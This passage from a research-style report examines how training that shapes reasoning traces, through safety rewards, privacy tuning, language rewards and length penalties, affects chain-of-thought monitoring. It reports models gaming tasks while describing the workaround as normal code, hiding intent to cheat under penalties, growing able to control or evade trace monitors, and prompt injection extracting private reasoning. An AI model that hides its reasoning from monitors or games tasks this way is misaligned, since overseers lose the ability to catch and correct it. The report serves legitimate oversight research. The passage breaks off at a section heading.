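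These safety scores cover the trace and the answer together, so they don't show how much each improved. Jiang and colleagues did not measure monitorability, and a high safety score doesn't imply it. In another experiment, they forced the untrained 7B model to leave its trace empty, and 99.7% of its responses on StrongREJECT were safe, although a CoT monitor would have had nothing to read.

### Rewards for safe reasoning

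A developer can instead score the trace during reinforcement learning. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a grader receives the user's request, a list of the request's main risks and the model's trace. It awards half a point if the trace identifies and analyses every listed risk, and another half if the trace contains nothing harmful. To count as harmless, the trace must also avoid speculating about specific materials, steps or techniques for carrying out a prohibited act.

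*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar method, called SARA. For a harmful request, SARA rewards both the answer and the reasoning trace. The trace's reward is its safety score multiplied by a score for how early it recognises the harmful intent. A trace that goes along with the request without giving explicit instructions might still score 0.3 for safety, but if it never recognises the harmful intent, its reward is 0.3 × 0 = 0.

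Both methods reward a model for writing that a request is dangerous, which a simple penalty for harmful words would not do. This could help a monitor detect dangerous requests. But both trace scores depend only on the wording, so a model could learn to open every trace with a warning and then reason as before.

Google DeepMind's framework helps to show when such rewards would conflict with the rest of training. If the best answer is a refusal, the model can recognise the danger, decline without working out the details, and earn the full reward with an honest trace. A conflict is more likely when a pharmacist asks which medicines are dangerous together, because a good answer requires the model to consider the combinations, and a strict grader might mark down a trace that lists them. The model would then earn the most reward by working out the combinations without writing them down. SARA uses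 a different reward for benign requests, which should reduce this problem as long as the training data labels borderline requests correctly.

### Teaching a model to follow privacy instructions

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treated the privacy problem as a failure to follow instructions. They took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems and had another model rewrite the traces to obey instructions about format, style or type of reasoning, such as using bullet points or writing in the voice of Albert Einstein. The resulting training sets had 1,000 to 3,000 examples, none with privacy instructions. They wanted to see whether a model that had learned to obey general instructions in its trace would also obey an instruction to keep secrets out of it.

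The training produced small sets of additional weights, called adapters. One adapter was active while the model wrote its trace, and another while it wrote the answer. The table shows results for six models. Trace privacy is the percentage of cases without a leak in a test where the trace must not reproduce passwords or the information they protect. Accuracy is from a separate set of mathematics problems.

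| Model | Trace privacy before | Trace privacy after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14.1 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13.3 | 79.0 | 41.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 11.7 | 54.4 | 34.9 | 19.6 |
| Phi 4 14B | 74.6 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 25.8 |

Traces became more private in every model except the smallest, but all six models lost more than a third of their accuracy in mathematics. Puerto and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their small training set and part to a more general trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions. On the privacy tests, they found no clear evidence that more private traces made the models less useful.

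They did not measure monitorability either, though they were aware of the danger and cite OpenAI's experiment with penalising talk of cheating as a reason for choosing fine-tuning over reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning avoids training against a monitor but still changes what the model writes. The study also detected leaks by searching for the exact secret, so it would have counted a paraphrase as private.

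*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) compared privacy prompts with fine-tuning and found that stronger models benefited more from prompts, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning to reduce leaks meaningfully. These results are more favorable to prompts than those of Green and colleagues or Otroshi Shahreza. As a next step, the paper proposes reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for private data in the trace, which would put direct pressure on the trace.

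### Two explanations for a clean trace

Suppose a user asks which household products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. Before training, the model lists several combinations in its trace and then refuses. After training, the trace contains only a remark that the information could hurt someone, and the model still refuses. The model may have stopped working out the combinations, or it may still recall them but have learned not to write them down.

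The difference hardly matters for this request, because the user gets a refusal in both cases. It would matter if a model trained to leave out harmful thoughts also did so in other work. An agent that considers disabling a safety check, for example, might leave that thought out too, which would remove the sentence a CoT monitor is meant to catch. Korbak and colleagues list training against offensive content as one pressure that could make a trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. The studies of cleaned traces described here don't establish whether the omissions spread to other tasks.

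Personal data is a different case, because the developer usually wants the model to use the data without writing it down. A travel assistant may need to take a user's disability into account to book a suitable room. Placeholders are a promising compromise. The model can write that it is choosing a room based on the user's health condition without naming the condition, which protects the user and still lets a monitor see how the model used the data. Deleting every reference to the condition would hide improper uses, such as recommending a more expensive insurance policy because of it.

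### Telling the explanations apart

A large improvement in a model's traces can exaggerate the improvement in its behaviour. Li, Hou and colleagues tried to make models safer without retraining them by using steering, which adds a signal to a model's activations as it runs to push them towards a pattern associated with safe text. On 2,000 held-out prompts, steering reduced one model's unsafe traces from 237 to 54 but its unsafe answers only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of the remaining unsafe answers must therefore have followed traces that the judges did not rate unsafe. Before steering, every unsafe answer could have followed an unsafe trace, given the totals. Traces and answers improved together in another model, so the mismatch isn't inevitable. Developers can check for it after training by comparing the changes in unsafe traces and unsafe answers.

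An intervention test can reveal whether a model still uses information that it no longer mentions. Otroshi Shahreza asked questions whose answers depended on a protected record, such as the age difference between two people, and then repeated each question with one relevant field of the record changed. A model that gets both versions right is probably using the record. Without written reasoning, most models got both right in 2% to 26% of pairs, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would succeed in 25%. With reasoning, they did better and retrieved the relevant birth date or diagnosis in their traces. If a model trained for privacy still got both versions right while omitting the birth date from its trace, it would be using the data without writing it down.

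The pattern of refusals can also reveal personal information. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned on refused to answer for 75% of people who had one, but for only 25% of those who didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". The traces showed the model checking the diagnosis before refusing. If training removed that step from the trace but the pattern of refusals stayed the same, the diagnosis would still be affecting the answers.

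Green and colleagues found a more direct case of this separation. They let each model finish reasoning, replaced the personal data in its trace with placeholders, and had it write the answer. On average, this made the models 8 percentage points less useful and 3 points more private, but QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 became no more private. A further experiment showed that these two models took personal data from the prompt in preference to the trace, so editing the trace did not change what their answers revealed.

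Researchers can also examine the model's activations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compared a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, with two monitors that read the beginning of a trace. All three predicted whether the response would be safe. After the model was trained with an objective designed to make its trace more informative, the monitors and the probe all improved on three sets of harmful requests. This shows that training a trace doesn't have to make it less useful to a monitor. The same comparison could test a method that cleans traces. If the monitors became worse but the probe did not, the relevant information would probably still be in the model. The model might not be using it, though, because a probe may detect information that the model has but doesn't use.

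*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced unsafe outputs more than fine-tuning did. It also made the model less uncertain about its next word at points such as "wait" or "hmm" when responding to unsafe prompts, which the paper interprets as less exploration of harmful ideas. But this measures uncertainty only about the written text, so a model that had learned to keep harmful alternatives out of its text could produce the same result.

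### Reasons to train traces anyway

There is reasonable evidence that safer reasoning leads to safer answers. In SafeChain's results for StrongREJECT, 61% of unsafe traces were followed by an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe traces. For WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%. Difficult prompts could cause both the unsafe traces and the unsafe answers, but the experiment with empty traces suggests that the reasoning also contributes. Without written reasoning, at least 95% of responses to StrongREJECT were safe in each of the six models tested, compared with 63.5% of answers in the original analysis. Leaving every trace empty would lose the benefits of reasoning, so training the model to reason more safely is an obvious alternative.

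A reward based only on the answer may not achieve this. *HarmThoughts* (2026) points out that two traces can lead to similarly safe-looking outputs after very different reasoning. Such a reward would treat a model that recognised the danger immediately the same as one that planned to comply and dropped that plan at the end.

Naming the danger may also help a model to refuse. *RAPO* (2026) makes this argument with a simplified mathematical model. It represents refusal as the response of a single neuron to a harmful concept, c₀. The response is δ before reasoning, and a response of 1 means that refusal is fully active. The argument treats every reasoning step that identifies the harmful intent as a small update to the neuron's weights, w. After t such steps, the weights are:

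w_new = w + ηt(1 − δ)c₀

Here η controls the size of each update. If c₀ has length 1, the neuron's response rises from δ to δ + ηt(1 − δ) after t updates. With invented values of δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, four updates raise it to 0.52. The derivation assumes that recognising harm activates refusal, so it offers only a possible mechanism for real models. If they do work this way, a developer could remove dangerous details from traces but should keep the sentences that identify the danger, which also help a monitor.

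The privacy harm is also real, and hiding the trace doesn't remove it. The models that Green and colleagues tested accidentally continued their reasoning in the answer 5.6% of the time. A simple prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker slips into the model's input, extracted additional private data from the reasoning in about a quarter of cases. Old traces can also leak later in a conversation. Otroshi Shahreza removed a protected record from the prompt after the first reply but left the reasoning in the history. In 8 of 57 conversations where that reasoning contained a hidden leak, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in its next reply.

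### Open-weight models and untrained traces

The case for clean traces is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't control who sees the raw trace. Even so, OpenAI decided "not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" for its two gpt-oss models, according to the model card, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. OpenAI hoped this would let other developers build CoT monitors and help researchers study monitorability.

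The card also warns that the traces can contain hallucinated content and language that doesn't meet OpenAI's usual safety policies. It tells developers not to show the traces to users without filtering, moderation or summarisation. Search Engine Journal reports that leaving the traces unrestricted raised the models' hallucination scores, but the passage it quotes in support says only that the traces can contain hallucinations.

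OpenAI's developer guide, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, adds that a trace might reveal rules from the instructions given to the model. Developers can't just discard the trace, because the models can call external tools, such as a search engine, while reasoning and need the trace for those calls to work well. Filtering the trace reliably is also difficult. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested rules, trained classifiers and language models as filters for personal data, and no filter was best in every respect.

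Cleaner traces would protect people who use an open model as released, but they wouldn't stop someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. In the drug-detection example in *TRACE*, a version of Qwen3-8B modified to stop it refusing wrote unsafe content in its trace and then gave explicit instructions in its answer.

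## Rules for the language, style and policy compliance of reasoning

Even when a model's reasoning contains no harmful or private content, the model can switch languages partway through, overlook the developer's safety policy or ignore a user's request about how to think. Developers can train models to follow rules on all three, and some of these rules make the reasoning easier to monitor. However, a model that gets better at following rules about its reasoning may also get better at leaving things out of it.

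### A reward for staying in one language

The best-known rule about language comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 models. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for using a required format, regardless of whether anyone could follow the reasoning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

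For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The training program adds to the accuracy reward the fraction of the trace's words that are in the target language. Suppose the target language is English and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the model answers correctly after a 400-word trace with 300 English words, it earns 1 + 300/400 = 1.75. With a trace entirely in English, it would earn 2.

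DeepSeek reports that its language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the language of the traces stayed consistent with the reward in place and became steadily less consistent without it. The model did about as well in mathematics either way, but slightly worse at coding with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. The loss may mean that switching languages sometimes helped the model, but an extra reward can also hurt performance by competing with the reward for accuracy.

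In Google DeepMind's framework, the language reward is orthogonal to most output rewards, because a model can describe a plan to cheat in English as truthfully as in a mixture of languages. The reward mainly helps human readers. A language model acting as a monitor can usually follow a trace that switches between English and Chinese, but an engineer investigating a flagged case may not be able to. The reward might also slow the drift away from readable English that Korbak and colleagues warn about.

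A reward that counts English words can't rule out drift into a private shorthand, because it doesn't check what the words mean. A trace in a shorthand made of English words would earn the full reward. GPT-6 Astra's traces already show a mild form of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose findings are included in OpenAI's system card for the model, reports that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could generally understand the raw traces, but they contained more phrases with unclear meanings. It expects that more context would clarify some of these phrases, but not all.

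### Training a model to consult a policy

A rule about policy affects what the model reasons about as well as how it writes. *Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method for teaching a model to recall the relevant safety policy in its trace and work out what the policy requires before it answers. For example, if a user asks how to print counterfeit train tickets, the model might recall in its trace that the policy prohibits instructions for fraud but allows general information, and then answer accordingly.

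OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe. To make training examples, it gives a model a request and the text of the relevant policy. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy and an answer that follows it. A grader that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the high-scoring ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the trace and the answer. Without the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn its contents to reproduce the trace.

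In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a grader given the policy scores the model's answers to safety-related requests. OpenAI hides the trace from this grader because, according to the paper, direct pressure on the trace at this stage could encourage deceptive reasoning.

Deliberative alignment trains directly on traces during fine-tuning but avoids rewarding them during reinforcement learning, whereas SARA and SAVeR$^2$ reward the trace. In deliberative alignment, the trained model imitates traces from a model that had the policy in its context when it chose its answer, so the wording starts out connected to a real decision. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that this connection lasts, since the trained model could learn to recite the policy out of habit and choose its answer on other grounds.

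References to policy can help a monitor, because an action that breaks a rule the trace has correctly stated is easy to flag. But a model can describe a violation in terms that make it sound acceptable. In one set of coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often described a workaround for gaming the task as normal code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording more ambiguous, and this contributed to a lower monitorability score on those tasks when traces were short. OpenAI says the wording is not necessarily deliberate obfuscation, and doesn't attribute it to policy training.

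### When users set the rules

Users and businesses that build on a model may also want to control how it reasons. A bank might want traces in its auditors' language, or a teacher might want the model to use a particular method. A developer that promises this control has to make the model comply, but when Green and colleagues asked models to use placeholders, the models almost never did.

The developer could fine-tune the model on traces that follow instructions, as Puerto and colleagues did to protect privacy, or use a grader that checks the trace for compliance. The grader would put direct pressure on the trace, and its effect on monitoring would depend on instructions the developer hasn't seen yet. An instruction to reason in French is harmless. But if a shop tells its sales assistant never to discuss commissions in its reasoning, and the assistant recommends the product with the highest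 commission, the trace won't reveal whether the commission influenced the choice. Giving a monitor access to the shop's instruction would explain why the subject is missing, but wouldn't provide evidence of what influenced the recommendation.

Developers can avoid this problem by applying users' preferences to the answer. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model released in November 2026, does this in at least one case. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that abbreviations and jargon from the model's reasoning can end up in its final answers on long tasks. OpenAI's guide suggests asking for a self-contained response without them, which makes the answer clearer without asking the model to change its reasoning.

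The larger concern about all these rules is that training a model to follow them may teach it the general skill of controlling how it writes about a problem while solving it. A model with something to hide would need the same skill. Training on harmless rules could strengthen it even if none of the rules removes anything a monitor needs.

### The CoT-Control benchmark

Researchers call this ability CoT controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from three universities published CoT-Control, a benchmark for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an established test, such as a science question or a software bug, with an instruction about the trace. The instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, to avoid certain words related to the problem, or to add a given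 word to every sentence. The controllability score is the percentage of traces that comply.

All 13 models in the study struggled to control their reasoning. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models it tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adds that most models stayed below 10%. The two accounts may not conflict, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and had replaced it by the time of the study, so OpenAI may not have counted it as current. The full list of models, in Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, also includes Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no Gemini model.

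The models were much better at controlling their answers. The Decoder reports that they followed instructions about the final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. They also understood the instructions about the trace, because they often noticed that they were breaking them. GPT-5.2, which had to avoid the word "XOR" (a logical operation), used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already," and then used it four more times.

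Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their traces, though the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning and harder problems reduced control. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. Prompts found through automated search increased control, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new types of instruction.

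OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It began publishing the measure in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which according to The Decoder controlled 0.3% of its traces at a length of 10,000 characters.

### The rise in 2026

The reassuring result did not hold for later models. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra compares three models on traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The score for GPT-5.4 Thinking isn't comparable because it was measured on traces of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English, and longer traces are harder to control.

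OpenAI compares traces of similar length because Astra tends to write short ones, and a simple average over all of its traces would exaggerate its advantage. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, since the models may need 1,000 tokens for different problems, and an instruction can itself change how much a model writes. But Astra's lead was consistent across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction, so these differences probably don't account for most of it.

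The system card shows how the three models responded when told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 reasoned normally and spent much of its trace discussing whether and how to obey. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less and eventually switched to mathematical symbols, apparently to avoid letter case, but never followed the instruction. Astra wrote a short derivation that followed the instruction from the first word. All three answered correctly.

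Another instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. But it only had to identify an official from a nickname, which a model can do from memory. It is harder for a model to control its trace this way when it needs the trace to work something out. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning in ordinary and seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

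AISI tested controllability separately and also found a large increase. Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are much higher than those OpenAI reports for its length band. Trace length could explain part of the difference, because AISI also found that control diminished significantly over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI had limited time for its tests, did not examine whether Astra evades monitors, and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

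OpenAI has published newer results on its models since these scores, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* of November 17, 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. This result concerns evasion itself, for which a controllability score is only indirect evidence.

### Why reinforcement learning can lower or raise control

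The March study gave developers some reason to expect that further training would keep controllability low. OpenAI tracked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model's controllability fell more than tenfold. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase controllability. It also links pretraining and architecture to how well models reason without a written trace.

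Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo model practised solving mathematics problems with checkable answers, and could have settled into a fixed way of reasoning that an unusual instruction did little to change. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach frontier models to follow detailed instructions in their answers, and that skill could transfer to the trace. In March, models were far better at controlling their answers than their traces, so there was plenty of skill to transfer.

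Trace length may also be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes traces longer, which makes them harder to control, and Astra's traces are shorter than its predecessor's. Length can't explain everything, though, because Astra scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol on traces of similar length.

Model-generated data, meaning text from earlier models that developers use to train later ones, may contain many examples of a model following instructions closely. If the data includes reasoning, a new model could also learn to treat the trace as something to write in a chosen style, much as Puerto and colleagues' models learned from rewritten solutions. To test these explanations, a developer would need to compare training runs that differ only in their tasks or their data.

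In March, OpenAI described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. If it kept that commitment with Astra, controllability rose without any reward for obeying instructions in the trace. In that case, a developer could set no rules for reasoning and still end up with a highly controllable model.

Removing instruction-following from training would be a poor remedy. Users want models that do as they ask, and in Xiong and colleagues' experiments on small models, training on instruction-following tasks improved monitorability. The same training might make reasoning traces both more revealing by default and easier to control on request.

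### How much a controllability score can predict

CoT-Control measures whether a model obeys an explicit instruction about its reasoning. A model evading detection would have to select what to leave out without being told, and still complete its task without writing that part down. OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that naturally pursue misaligned goals. It also warns that the benchmark covers only a narrow set of ways to control a reasoning trace, so it could overestimate or underestimate how well models can do this.

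The connection between control and evasion is also inconsistent in practice. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication that covered the November study, in some tests models with more control over their traces were no better at escaping monitoring. GPT-6 Astra is more controllable and less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in ordinary tests most of the drop in monitorability comes from shorter traces, so the comparison doesn't show that control caused the drop. OpenAI calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still interprets the trends in controllability and in reasoning without a trace as signs that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

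A low score doesn't guarantee monitorability either. Baker and colleagues penalised a model for revealing its intention to cheat, so the reward favoured attempts that left the evidence out, whether or not the model could follow instructions about its reasoning.

Rewards can also make a trace reveal more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding a trace for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the trace reduces uncertainty about that output. The reward requires neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour. The researchers applied it to three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one because of earlier training to obfuscate and another because of compression. Monitorability improved in all three. However, a trace can predict an answer without revealing why the model chose it. If a hint led the model to option B, a trace that argues for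 B on other grounds would still predict the answer well, and a monitor looking for the hint's influence would miss it.

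## Shortening traces to cut inference cost

Developers have a reason to shorten traces even if they set no rules about what a trace may contain. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network, so a trace twice as long keeps the user waiting about twice as long. Longer traces also need more memory, because the model stores data about every earlier token. They need more computation too, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling a trace from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 500,000 to about 2 million.

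Arora and Zanette (2025) warn in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that such costs could make even a large company run its reasoning models at a loss. In their example of padding, the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote more than a page about apples, fingers, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic when asked for the sum of 1 and 1. After they trained it to be brief, its trace was three sentences long.

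Removing the Roman numerals doesn't make a trace harder to monitor. But a reward for brevity discourages any sentence that doesn't improve the answer, including some that are needed for monitoring.

### A flat price per token

The simplest way to shorten traces is to charge the same amount for every token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this reward:

reward = original reward − α × L / L_max

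L is the response length, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The paper recommends a small α so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. One version applies the penalty to wrong answers too, to discourage the model from using tokens on problems it can't solve.

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A correct answer with a 2,000-token trace earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If 300 of those tokens only explain why the model followed a hint in the prompt, leaving them out raises the reward to 0.83. If the 300 tokens are part of a calculation, leaving them out might reduce accuracy from 100% to 90%. The average reward would then be 0.9 − 0.17 = 0.73, which is 0.07 lower than with the full trace.

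With this penalty, 100 tokens are worth writing only if they raise accuracy by at least one percentage point. Training will therefore tend to remove the explanation and keep the calculation. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the penalty affects a model's propensity to reason in text before it affects the necessity of doing so.

A model doesn't need 300 tokens, however, to disclose that it followed a hint. A ten-token admission incurs a penalty of only 0.001, which is a very weak incentive to leave it out compared with the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. A flat penalty should therefore put much more pressure on long explanations than on short admissions.

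Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) prove in *Reasoning as Compression* that a linear length penalty treats all tokens as equally informative. They start from a general penalty on a trace, the sum of −log Q(token) over its tokens, where Q is the probability that a reference model gives each token. Each token's −log Q(token) is called its surprisal, and it is high for unexpected tokens. If Q gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V, then each token adds log V to the penalty, and a trace of T tokens has a penalty of T × log V, which is linear in its length.

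### Penalties relative to other attempts

A flat price weighs most heavily on hard problems, which need long traces. Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each correct answer with other correct answers to the same problem:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ((L − mean) / SD))

Correctness is 1 or 0. The mean and standard deviation (SD) are computed from the lengths of the model's correct attempts at that problem. σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An attempt of average length gives σ = 0.5.

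Suppose the correct attempts average 2,000 tokens with an SD of 500, and α is 0.4. A correct attempt earns 0.8 at 2,000 tokens, about 0.89 at 1,500, and about 0.71 at 2,500. A wrong answer earns 0, so a long correct answer always earns more than a short wrong one. Dropping the 300-token explanation from a trace of average length raises the reward by about 0.06, twice as much as in the flat example. The pressure to shorten traces continues as they get shorter, because the average falls with them.

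Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps at several strengths. The table shows the average response length in tokens and the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school problems), MATH500 (harder problems) and AIME 2024 (a competition).

| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K correct | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 correct | AIME tokens | AIME correct |
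|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 | 92.6 | 4,044 | 93.3 | 13,173 | 55.7 |
| α = 0 | 1,346 | 93.6 | 3,340 | 92.7 | 11,725 | 53.7 |
| α = 0.1 | 813 | 91.7 | 2,824 | 92.1 | 10,893 | 51.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 249 | 88.9 | 1,978 | 88.3 | 9,209 | 53.3 |
| α = 0.4 | 106 | 82.3 | 1,719 | 83.3 | 9,832 | 51.3 |

Responses to the easiest problems shrank the most. Compared with training without a penalty, α = 0.4 cut response length by 92% on GSM8K but only 16% on AIME. This is good for efficiency, but traces would also shrink most for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

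The value of α can also be a poor guide to the strength of the pressure. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward and divide the result by the standard deviation. Suppose every attempt at a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their average is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest attempt gets a score of (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3. The α cancels out, so a tiny penalty exerts as much pressure as a large one. When Arora and Zanette left this normalisation in, length and accuracy both fell sharply. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes similar collapses early in training, and a method, GRPO-λ, that applies the length penalty only to problems the model already solves often enough.

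The Chinese model Kimi k1.5 is an early example of a developer using a length penalty in its own training. According to *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), the penalty was part of the model's reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette say the method is similar in principle to theirs but appears to have no adjustable setting for trading accuracy against length.

### Target lengths and hard caps

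Another method lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with targets from 100 to 4,000. Their first reward was:

reward = correctness − α × |target − L|

The penalty α is 0.0003 for each token above or below the target length. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and so does one of 500. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to go below the target. If the model finishes the calculation with 300 tokens left, it can use them to explain itself without losing reward.

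A second version treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (target − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer at the target length earns 0.5 and one 500 tokens shorter earns 0.65, so the model again has an incentive to drop optional text. On mathematics, the trained models missed the requested length by about 3% on average. The maximum-length model was as accurate as a comparable model without length control, and the exact-length model was about one percentage point less accurate.

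A hard cap on length gives a correct answer no reward if it exceeds a token budget. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, which uses such a cap and tightens it in stages. Under a 2,000-token budget, correct answers of 1,000 and 1,900 tokens earn the same reward. The cap puts no pressure on the explanation until the trace reaches the limit, when the model must cut something or lose the entire reward.

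Developers can also cap traces without training, by stopping the model at a token limit. Arora and Zanette found that stopping the untrained 7B model at 8,000 tokens reduced its AIME score from 55.7% to 41.0%. When the budget is very small, a model can do better by not reasoning at all. In one test in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model scored 56.0% with 512 tokens for its trace and answer together, and 87.0% when it answered directly with a limit of 256. Reserving half of the 512 tokens for the answer made no difference, so the problem was the quality of the short reasoning rather than a lack of room for the answer. A developer on such a tight budget would turn reasoning off, which would leave a CoT monitor with nothing to read.

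### What developers are known to use

A few developers have explained how they shorten traces. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward, then about 100 with their maximum-length reward, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a length reward that applies only to correct answers.

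Less is public about the leading models of 2026. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) notes that each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6 has five or six effort settings, but these public settings don't show which reward produced them. In explaining GPT-6 Astra's short traces, OpenAI doesn't identify which part of training produced them, so the model's lower monitorability can't be used to measure the effect of a length penalty.

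### Conflicting results on hints

The most direct evidence on whether shortening traces makes them less faithful comes from small open models, and it conflicts. Arora and Zanette's models with shortened traces seemed to become less faithful in tests with hints. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a 2026 write-up of experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague, reports the opposite.

Feron and his colleague trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward. They then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with and without a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion. For the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they measured how often the trace used the hint as a reason for that answer. The rate rose with a stronger length penalty in the reward and with more training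 steps. Across models, it rose roughly in line with how much the penalty had shortened the model's mathematics traces.

Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of a faithful trace. Arora and Zanette searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and his colleague had a language model judge whether the trace contained a statement that the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes in its trace that the professor prefers A and that it should reason independently, then answers A. The word search would count this trace as faithful, but the judge would not.

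To check this explanation, they applied the word search to Arora and Zanette's trained models and got results consistent with the original ones for all but one version. They also had to try different positions for the hint, because its place in the prompt changed the rates considerably. When they applied their own judge to the same models, the rate at which traces stated that the model relied on the hint rose with the penalty. The two measurements are therefore compatible, because a length penalty can reduce how often traces mention the hint while increasing how often they state that the model relied on it.

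A monitor could use a bare mention to decide where to look, and an admission is much stronger evidence. Neither result fully measures monitorability, because both cover only cases in which the answer changed. Calculating g-mean² would also require knowing how often a monitor wrongly flags traces that the hint didn't influence. The penalty may also change which questions the model gets wrong under a hint, so the traces before and after training may come from different questions.

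### Why admissions might increase

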